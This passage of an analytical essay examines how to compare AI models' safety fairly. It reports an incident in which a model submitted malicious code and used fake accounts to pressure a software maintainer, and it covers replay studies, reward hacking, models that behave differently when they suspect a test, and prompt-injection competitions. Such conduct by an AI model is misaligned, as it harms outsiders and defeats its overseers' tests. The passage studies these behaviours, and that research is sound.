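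Nayan and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when they told the models that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they described the situation as real. The second wording worked at least as well as the first, which suggests that the models weren't more careful because they believed they were being tested. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by 30 percentage points in one small Qwen model.

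Whether a model refuses a request also depends on which kind of test it takes the request to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared continuations of reasoning that treated a request as a capability test with continuations of reasoning that treated it as a safety test. Over 52 prompts, the refusal rate was 21.9 points lower under the capability framing. Without the 21 most influential prompts, the average difference was only 4.6 points, which implies about 47 points on those 21. A single rate of "awareness" would combine reasoning that raises the refusal rate with reasoning that lowers it.

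### The AISI replays

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations.

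*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's full analysis. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation, then wrote 100 similar scenarios and ran eight models on them. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

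| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
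| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same failure rate, but the reasons for that rate suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

Safety training may explain why the newer Claude models failed less often than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

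The formula above gives a rough idea of how much awareness would be needed to explain the whole fall. If a model never attacks once it recognises the test, and Mythos 5.1 would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to get from 60% to 0.3%, assuming recognition is random. But if the model becomes suspicious when it is tempted to attack, recognition in about 60% of runs would be enough, provided these were the runs in which it would have attacked. Awareness could therefore explain the entire fall. I think these figures are probably also compatible with some real improvement, though they can't establish it.

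Another kind of awareness may bias the results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely, so its 32% rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still broke the limits of its task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded it for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad. In the replays, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one. It made more invalid arguments of this kind than less capable Claude models, and all those the researchers identified favoured continuing the attack. They infer that general capability doesn't explain the difference.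 Their comparison rules out a simple lack of ability as the explanation, but a more capable model might also be better at finding excuses.

### Isolating one training difference

Several designs can separate a training difference from the others without a capability score.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One base model with different post-training | Size and early training data | Whether the effect comes through capability |
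| Successive checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Everything before the earlier checkpoint | Whether a stage would have the same effect in another order |
| An open training process, rerun with one change | Everything except that change | How much results vary between training runs |
| One model with reasoning on and off | The trained model itself | What the reasoning training did |

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used the first design to study specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The study compared four pairs of open models, each a model and a version developed from it with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model gamed the scoring more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

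Part of the increase reflects greater ability. In one coding setting, a model had to work through a set of files and could cheat by inventing an answer for an empty one, but the earlier models often couldn't get far enough to cheat. Gaming rose by an average of 301% across the three coding settings and by 43% in the other five. The researchers deliberately chose exploits that take little skill, such as picking a wrong answer that the grader would reward, so the smaller figure is probably better evidence of a change in the models' inclinations.

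The smallest increase, 32%, came from the Olmo pair. The earlier Olmo model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it had in effect already had some reasoning training. This kind of training, called distillation, can therefore hide an effect even when both models come from the same family.

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, can show when a weakness appears. Olmo 3's developer publishes checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well these versions judge sources. The score for telling coherent from incoherent descriptions of methods fell from 0.44 after fine-tuning to 0.39 after preference training, then rose to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement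 learning. The corresponding score for statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, so every version was easy to fool with fabricated figures.

Heidari and colleagues applied the same design to evaluation awareness. In the larger Olmo 3 model, the share of outputs with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. In the smaller model, the share was highest after fine-tuning. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 allow an even narrower comparison. Bharadwaj notes on the Alignment Forum that they share all their training data and differ only in Olmo 3.1's additional reinforcement learning.

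Switching a model's reasoning on and off tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of reasoning training, which the model keeps even when it answers at once. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed the scoring more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. But the two Claude models gamed it as much or more with no reasoning at all. Nayan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on hardly changed how well Qwen3 models detected tests.

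Outsiders can use this last design on many closed models, but they can rarely use the other designs. Developers usually release only the final version and withhold the base model, the checkpoints and the training data. AISI had far better access than most evaluators, including the models' full reasoning and versions with the cyber safeguards switched off, but it still lacked the training information it needed to determine why Mythos 5 attacked. Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing the unfiltered Kimi would have defeated the purpose of the filtering. Developers can still run a safety test on versions with and without a particular kind of training and publish each version's failure rate and capability score.

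## Differences in how models are deployed and tested

The same trained model can score very differently depending on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

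ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays, and the adapted one, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Safety tests, too, always measure a model in a particular configuration of instructions, filters, tools, limits, host and grader. If two developers' models run in different configurations, part of the apparent difference between the developers may come from the configurations.

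### Instructions, filters and tools

The system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's request. Cautions in it usually lower the failure rate, while pressure to finish the task can raise it. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed cautions, such as advice against unnecessary logins, from the planning instructions of two web agents running on GPT-4o. Of the harmful user requests that reached the planning stage, Browser Use then stopped 43.5% there, down from 73.9%, and Agent-E stopped 69.8%, down from 92.9%. The sample was 100 tasks, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

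Filters are separate programs that block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. They reduce how often users see harmful answers without changing the model. If a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and the model produces them 10% of the time, users see them 1% of the time. An unfiltered model that produces them only 4% of the time then looks four times worse. A buyer should test each product with its filter on, but someone comparing training methods should switch the filter off or give both models the same one.

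Tools and the rest of the harness can raise or lower the failure rate, because they help an agent finish both ordinary tasks and harmful ones. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder. A harness can also protect the model by hiding irrelevant parts of a web page. When Wu and colleagues made Agent-E pass every page element to GPT-4o, the share of web attacks that it stopped at this stage fell from 56.9% to 50.7%.

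### Reasoning, limits and repeated attempts

Testers can often choose how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six reasoning levels in both setups.

| Reasoning level | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
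| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum reasoning adds 45 points in the standard setup and less than 1 point in the adapted one. A study that varied reasoning in only one setup would therefore give a misleading answer for the other. In safety tests, it is hard to predict even whether extra reasoning will raise or lower the failure rate, since it can help a model recognise an attack or find a way to cheat.

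An output limit can cut off one model's answers more often than another's. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the same 150 mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit cut off 49 of 450 Qwen outputs (10.9%) before a final answer, but only 5 of 300 DeepSeek outputs (1.7%). With a limit of 8,192 tokens, no DeepSeek outputs were cut off before a final answer. Of the five that had been, three were now correct and two were wrong, so a cut-off answer shouldn't automatically count as either.

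In a safety test, a cut-off run may look safe because the model never reached the harmful part, or unsafe if the model was about to refuse. Step limits have a similar effect on agents. In one case from Wu and colleagues, an agent called Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. It refused at first, but it failed to notice that it had already submitted the form and kept trying. Over several rounds, its reasoning went from treating the field as unsafe to treating it as necessary, and it entered the number. The run might have counted as safe under a stricter step limit.

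More attempts also raise the measured rate if one success is enough for the attacker. When each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 2% of single attempts would fail at least once in about 18% of cases with ten attempts each (1 − 0.98^10). That is three times the rate of a model that fails on 6% of single attempts and gets only one attempt per case. Real attempts are rarely independent, and attackers in a public competition may try harder against some models than others.

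The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, affects what testers can find by repeating a prompt. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, so ten attempts with the same prompt produce nearly the same answer. An attack that works one time in ten at an ordinary temperature may always fail or always work at zero.

### Hosts and silent changes

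Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies host the same model. In principle, it should give the same results on every host. Writing for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, Clark (2025) concedes in *Provider Variance* that results differ between hosts in practice.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of serving software by running five open models on six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and chosen sampling settings fixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points across programs. An analyst who saw two such results under different model names could easily mistake the gap for a difference in safety training.

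Hidden default settings explained much of the 16.6-point gap in accuracy. Ollama penalised repeated words, which disrupted long reasoning, and added an extra marker at the beginning of the prompt. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. These gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Smaller differences remained after such corrections because the programs round numbers and order calculations differently.

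The five models kept the same order as with the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, because most of them were far apart in ability. In the other combination, two models switched places on a 198-question test and finished only one question apart.

A bad host can also undermine a comparison between developers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared the written reasoning of 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 often produced nonsense, while Claude models were more readable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 test with the original code but a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3 and the share of wrong answers from 40% to 29%, though both hosts appeared to use the same level of numerical compression. The original paper's author accepted that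 bad hosting had distorted the results, and regretted not running a capability test on each host.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie found in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that choosing an open model and a temperature of zero does not ensure reproducible results if a routing service picks the host. If one host becomes unavailable between the baseline test and the test of a safety method, a difference caused by the change of host can be mistaken for an effect of the method.

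A company can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a way to detect this. They stored many models' answers to safety questions, then asked each of 16 hosted models 500 of the questions again and looked for the closest match. Even an unchanged model doesn't always repeat its answers, so they first measured how often its answers vary. The method identified 13 of 14 distinct models, and correctly did not separate two listings that seemed to be the same model. Researchers can use the same idea by asking a fixed set of questions at the beginning and end of a study. A mismatch shows that the behaviour changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new filter or different serving software.

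### Graders, and what OpenAI said about comparability

The model or program that grades the answers can also favour one of the models being compared. In Yang and Hou's study, a simple program that checked answers for equivalence put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. Three language models then reviewed some of the answers it had rejected, and accepting those that all three judged correct put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead.

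The reviewers saw 70 of the 75 rejected DeepSeek outputs but only 24 of the 77 rejected Qwen outputs, mainly because 49 of the 77 had no final answer to review. The reversal therefore depends on which answers the reviewers saw as well as on the graders. A safety study has the same problem if researchers double-check only the results that surprise them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) said that in its half it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it had different access to the two companies' models and was much more familiar with its own. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI usually tested the Claude models with reasoning on, but in one jailbreak test they did better with it off.

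OpenAI also left out tests that used developer messages, a kind of instruction that the two companies structure differently. Another test replayed conversations that human testers had designed against particular OpenAI models, so it could miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

Uneven grading also affected the results on one set of jailbreaks, where Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of that gap. The automated grader tended to mark subtle redirections as failures and blunt refusals as successes, and it made these errors more often with the Claude models. Even allowing for the errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly did much worse than the other models.

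### Six harnesses and seven models

Wu and colleagues used a crossed design, running every combination of six web-agent harnesses and seven models. The 505 attacks were 160 harmful user requests, 158 planted instructions and 187 web pages with deceptive features such as fake pop-ups. The researchers recorded clicks and form entries on the web pages themselves, so they didn't depend on each harness's logs.

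They also paired each attack with a harmless task that needed the same actions. If the attack failed and the agent couldn't do the harmless task either, they excluded the case as a failure of ability. The attack success rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the attack succeeded. It averaged 32.6%, ranging from 20.2% to 42.3% across harnesses and from 22.9% to 41.7% across models.

This measure is slightly unfair to weak agents because it excludes cases of inability only when the attack fails. Suppose two agents each fall for 20 of 100 attacks. One can do the harmless version of all the other 80, so its rate is 20 / 100 = 20%. The other can do only 40 of them, so its rate is 20 / 60 = 33%. This bias can't explain why Agent-E had the lowest attack success rate, since 39% of its cases were failures of ability, compared with 15% for Skyvern 2.0, which had one of the highest rates.

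The following four results from the study show how a harness can reverse a ranking. Lower is better.

| Model | In Skyvern 2.0 | In Agent-E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 16.2% | 36.7% |
| Average | 39.8% | 20.5% | 30.1% |

GPT-4o fails 34.7 points more often than Claude in the Skyvern 2.0 harness, but 8.6 points less often in Agent-E. Adjusting for general capability cannot remove this reversal, because each model's capability score is the same in both harnesses. If Claude's greater capability justified a failure rate 10 points lower, GPT-4o would still be 24.7 points worse in Skyvern 2.0 and 18.6 points better in Agent-E. Claude's unadjusted failure rate is 13 points lower on average across the two harnesses, but that average is little help to a company that uses Agent-E, where GPT-4o fails less often.

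To divide up the variation, start with how far each average lies from the overall average of 30.1%. The models' averages lie 6.5 points from it and the harnesses' averages 9.6 points. Adding the two effects predicts 33.2% for Claude in Skyvern 2.0, which is 10.8 points too high, and the other three predictions miss by the same amount. The shares are proportional to the squares:

model : harness : combination = 6.5² : 9.6² : 10.8² ≈ 17% : 37% : 46%

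The combination matters most here because these models and harnesses show one of the study's clearest reversals. The same calculation on all 42 published results gives about 27% for the model, 54% for the harness and 19% for the combination. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, so random variation between runs accounts for little of that 19%.

Wu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the individual cases and found that the model, the harness and their combination all had highly significant effects. The test statistic was somewhat larger for the model than for the harness, so it would be unwise to conclude that harnesses generally matter twice as much. The shares also depend on which models and harnesses were sampled. The harness would have looked more important if the seven models had been very similar, and less important if the six harnesses had been.

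### Identical settings or each model's best

ARC Prize publishes results from both its standard and adapted setups because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models through the same simple interface, while the adapted setup tests how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. Each setup has a drawback for safety comparisons.

Testing models under identical settings can handicap a model that normally runs under different ones. For example, the standard setup discards hidden reasoning that GPT-6 Astra would otherwise keep. In a safety test, a handicap like this might raise a model's failure rate by making it easier to confuse, or lower it by leaving the model too disorganised to complete a harmful task.

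The same setting can also affect models differently, as the 2,048-token limit did, and this applies to reasoning levels too. Willison (2026) notes that Gemini 4 Carbon has no "xhigh" level, although two other Gemini 4 models do. In one of his comparisons, Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at "high" and 31,477 at "xhigh". Matching models on tokens or cost may be fairer than matching them on setting names. The simplest remedy for output limits is to raise them until they cut off almost no answers from any model.

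Testing each model with its best settings avoids most handicaps, but the results then reflect both the model and the product built around it. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, Gemini Computer Use and Claude Computer Use, with their built-in models. Attacks succeeded 15.1% and 16.9% of the time, about half the average for the open-source harnesses. These results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models, because neither product was tested with another model. The settings a tester finds also depend on how hard they looked, and a developer usually knows its own model best.

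A buyer should test the settings the product will use, including its filters. A researcher comparing training methods should normally use identical settings, after checking that they don't severely impair any model. A regulator may need both kinds of test, because a developer can show care through a good filter as well as through safety training. If a developer's model does better only with the developer's own settings, the harness and filters probably account for much of the difference.

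### Matching the capability score to the test

A capability score also depends on the configuration in which the model was tested. Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally do not use the same harness for different models on the same benchmark. Their index is still a useful broad summary, but a model's score on it may not reflect the model's ability in a particular safety test.

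Like other inflated scores, a capability score obtained with a more favourable harness than the safety test uses distorts the adjustment. Suppose a model scores 150 with its developer's harness but would score 144 with the test's plain one, and each point lowers the failure rate by 1 percentage point. The failure rate predicted from the higher score is then 6 percentage points too low, so the model looks less safe than it should compared with equally capable models. If capability raises this kind of failure, the error makes the model look safer instead.

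The problem is often small for exam-style tests. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. Exceptions include the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond but averaged 55% in Epoch AI's 16 runs. Agent tests need more care because the harness can affect scores, as it does on SWE-bench Verified. It is safest to run at least a short capability test with the same host, harness, reasoning level and limits as the safety test. Harmless versions of the safety tasks work well for this.

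### A procedure for separating the effects

The first step is to record the configuration. For a model run on the tester's own machines, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the serving program and its version, the exact model file, its numerical precision, the hardware, the sampling settings and the prompt format. For a hosted model, testers should record the provider, the exact model name, the date and every setting sent with the request. If requests go through a routing service, testers should also record which host answered each one. For a safety study, they should also record the system prompt, filters, harness, tools, limits, number of attempts and grader.

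Published papers often omit this information. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers whose authors had run open models themselves but provided no code, and only 36% of those papers named the serving program. Without such details, readers of a published comparison can't tell whether both models were tested under the same conditions.

The next step is to change one part at a time and repeat a sample of the test. If a different grader changes the gap between two models by 1 point and a different reasoning level changes it by 12, the reasoning level warrants a larger experiment than the grader does. But this method misses effects that depend on a combination of parts, such as the large effect of reasoning on Astra in only one of the two setups.

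The parts that matter most should therefore use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same test cases. Two or three harnesses are enough to reveal a large reversal, and each additional one requires running every model on every test case again. The analyst can then add terms to the logistic regression for the harness and for each combination of model and harness, and report how much variation each accounts for.

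The study should report the failure rate for every combination of model and harness, as well as the averages. If one developer's models fail less often in every harness at similar capability, the choice of harness probably doesn't explain the gap. If the ranking changes between harnesses, the study should name the harness whenever it says which model is safer.

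## Do more capable models resist attacks better?

In the AgentDojo results from 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Larger studies have since found a slight tendency for more capable models to be harder to attack, but they tested too few models to establish it. They also found large differences in attack success between models with similar capability scores.

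### Two competitions with human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition in which 464 people planted instructions in material that agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

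The correlation between these rates and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so more capable models tended to do slightly better, but chance could easily produce a correlation that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of that gap arises because Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a graphical interface. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios. Without them, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a smaller margin.

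The organisers turned off reasoning where they could, to be fair to models that don't have it, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The GPQA scores came from outside sources, which may have tested some of the other models with reasoning on. Only Kimi K2 was later tested both ways on the same attacks, which succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. One model is too little evidence to correct the other models' results.

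Attackers also chose which models to attack and how long to persist. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, so no model was ignored. But the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so an attacker who finds an attack that works can raise the rate by reusing it with small changes. Successes against Gemini sped up at one point, possibly because of such a discovery.

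To compare the models more fairly, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all of them, leaving out the graphical scenarios for models without image support. Claude Opus 4.5 still did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a success rate of 45% against it, lower than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). Gemini's last place in the competition therefore depended partly on how people had attacked it, but it still did worse than Kimi K2 in the replay.

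The replays are also biased because each model faced attacks that had already succeeded against it. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had already succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus. At least half of those 44 worked on Opus again, accounting for about a third of all successes against it. Without those 44 attacks, Opus's rate would have been at most 1.7%.

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report on an earlier competition on the same platform, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models. They acknowledge a "non-negligible negative correlation" between GPQA scores and attack success, but conclude, mainly from a few pairs of models, that there is little or no consistent relation. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but differed substantially in vulnerability,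 while GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o without being correspondingly harder to attack.

Pairs in which the more capable model is also more vulnerable are weak evidence against a general trend. If capability and attack success had a correlation of −0.31 and both followed a normal distribution, the more capable of two random models would still be the more vulnerable one 40% of the time. Even with a correlation of −0.7, this would happen 25% of the time, so exceptions would be easy to find.

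The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. In its supporting chart, GPQA scores account for 9.7% of the variation in attack success, a correlation of about 0.31 in size. But the chart uses attacks from the 2025 competition, so it does not independently confirm the evidence from that competition.

### Longer runs and successful attacks

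*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 56 attacks instead of human attackers. Nineteen models worked on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and organising files, in 26,220 runs with planted instructions and no added defences. A language model judged whether the agent had acted on the planted instruction, even partially, so an agent that started the attack but failed to finish it got no credit for resisting. The attack success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

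Attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores. The chart covers 16 models but leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the tasks themselves. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%. A spending limit cut off many of that model's runs, so the researchers warn against treating its result as robustness.

Nguyen and colleagues also publish the share of tasks that each model completed when not under attack, according to the tasks' automatic checks. Across the 18 models with this score, its correlation with attack success is about +0.03, or +0.16 without Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores resisted attacks slightly better, but this advantage disappears when the capability score comes from the tasks themselves.

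Models that took more steps on the tasks when not under attack were more vulnerable to attacks, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, however, longer runs were no more likely than shorter ones to end in a successful attack (correlation about zero). This suggests that the difference between models doesn't arise because longer runs give an agent more chances to meet a planted instruction and act on it.

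An invented example shows how both results can be true. Model A takes 10 steps on some tasks and 20 on others, and attacks succeed 10% of the time at either length. Model B takes 30 or 40 steps, and attacks succeed 30% of the time at either length. Comparing the models' averages suggests that each extra step adds 1 percentage point, but run length doesn't affect the success rate within either model. Using run length as a covariate would wrongly remove the entire 20-point gap between A and B.

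In the real data, thorough models may take more steps and also be more inclined to follow any instruction they find. The correlation could also be due to chance, since 0.50 falls just short of the usual significance threshold for 15 models. The absence of a link within models doesn't prove that run length is harmless, because those runs were under attack, and an attack can lengthen a run by giving the agent extra work or shorten it by making the agent stop early.

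Two weaknesses affect all these figures. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human reviewers saw the agent comply with the planted instruction, though that sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The number of runs per model varied from 94 to 1,977. A model's attack success rate also depends partly on which tasks it attempted, because the average rate ranged from 4.6% on one task to 51.6% on another.

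The harness also affects whether attacks succeed. When the researchers replayed 456 previously successful combinations of model, task and attack in two commercial coding harnesses, only 22% succeeded again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too.

### A weak effect or too few models

The three correlations are nearly the same, and each is compatible with very different conclusions. The intervals below come from a standard formula that treats models as independent. For the first row, we assume that the correlation covers all 19 models in the 2025 benchmark.

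| Study | Models | Capability score | Correlation with attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou, Lin and colleagues | 19 | GPQA | −0.31 | −0.67 to +0.17 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | GPQA Diamond | −0.31 | −0.74 to +0.29 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 | −0.68 to +0.25 |

The studies in the table are too small to show that capability hardly matters. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study would need about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and none of these studies has close to that many. They were therefore likely to find no significant correlation even if a modest link exists.

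Combining the three rows gives a correlation of −0.30, with an interval from −0.55 to almost exactly zero. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models share a developer. The best single estimate is that more capable models tend to be slightly harder to attack, but a correlation of zero remains plausible.

These studies can't show that capability is irrelevant, but they make it unlikely that a linear adjustment for these scores would remove most of the differences between models. Attack success rates in INFUSE had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across models. With a correlation of −0.28, a model one standard deviation more capable than another would have a rate about 3 points lower, and adjusting for capability would leave 96% of the standard deviation in attack success rates. Even with a correlation of −0.55, it would leave 84%.

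A different capability score could explain more of the variation in how well models resist attacks. Several models in the Arena had similar GPQA scores, which makes any link harder to see, and random error in the scores weakens the observed link further. The completion rates in INFUSE are some evidence against this explanation, since they are a more relevant score but showed a weaker link.

### Models from the same developer

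Each row of the next table compares models from one developer and one generation, which usually differ less in their safety training.

| Models, from less to more capable | Source | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | Nguyen and colleagues | 18.7%, 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash | Nguyen and colleagues | 17.6%, 23.2% |
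| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B | Nguyen and colleagues | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 | Nguyen and colleagues | 8.4%, 26.3% |

Attack success rates fall as capability increases in two model families and rise in three. If greater capability reliably protected models, and the overall correlation were weak only because developers differ, the rates should fall in nearly every family.

The Claude trend is the best-known example of capability going with resistance, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Much of the trend also comes from the rule that an attack succeeds only if the model's reply conceals it. When the models carried out the harmful action, Haiku's replies met the criteria for concealment 41.9% of the time, Sonnet's 37.1% and Opus's 23.7%. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that they carried out the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and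 2.1% of attempts. Opus was therefore somewhat less likely than Haiku to carry out the action, and much less likely to conceal it when it did. Haiku also had reasoning on while the other two had it off, so the models differed in more than capability.

An agent can be good at its tasks and still be vulnerable to attack, as GPT-5 was. It often mistook planted instructions for legitimate steps in its task and carried them out alongside the user's work, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. GPT-5.4 was just as good at the tasks when nobody attacked it, but attacks on it succeeded 12.6% of the time, less than half the rate for GPT-5. A separate check for physical traces of the attack, such as altered files, found a smaller gap (25.8% for GPT-5 against 19.6% for GPT-5.4), but the models' ability at the tasks doesn't explain either difference.

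Google's models also improved between generations. In the Arena replays, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had been developed against it, but even if all of those succeeded, its rate on the others was still about 37%. Greater capability, new training against planted instructions, or both may have contributed to the improvement, and the replays can't separate their effects.

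Later results also vary among models from the same developer. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), published by the security company F5, gave four Anthropic models security scores between 94.7 and 98.0 in August, although their average performance on capability tests ranged from 23.7% to 59.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the four, scored higher on security than Claude Opus 5. All four security scores are so close to the top of the scale that a small benefit from capability would be hard to see.

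*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested how much ten models' performance dropped when their work was disturbed, though not by attacks. It measured the drop as a share of each model's undisturbed score, so that weak models would not look robust just because they had fewer points to lose. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share, but the trend was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, yet on one of the two benchmarks, one lost more than ten times as much as the other. The models' robustness ranking on that benchmark was also almost unrelated to their ranking on the other, so even a good measure of robustness in one setting may be a poor predictor of robustness in another.

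### Developers' defensive work

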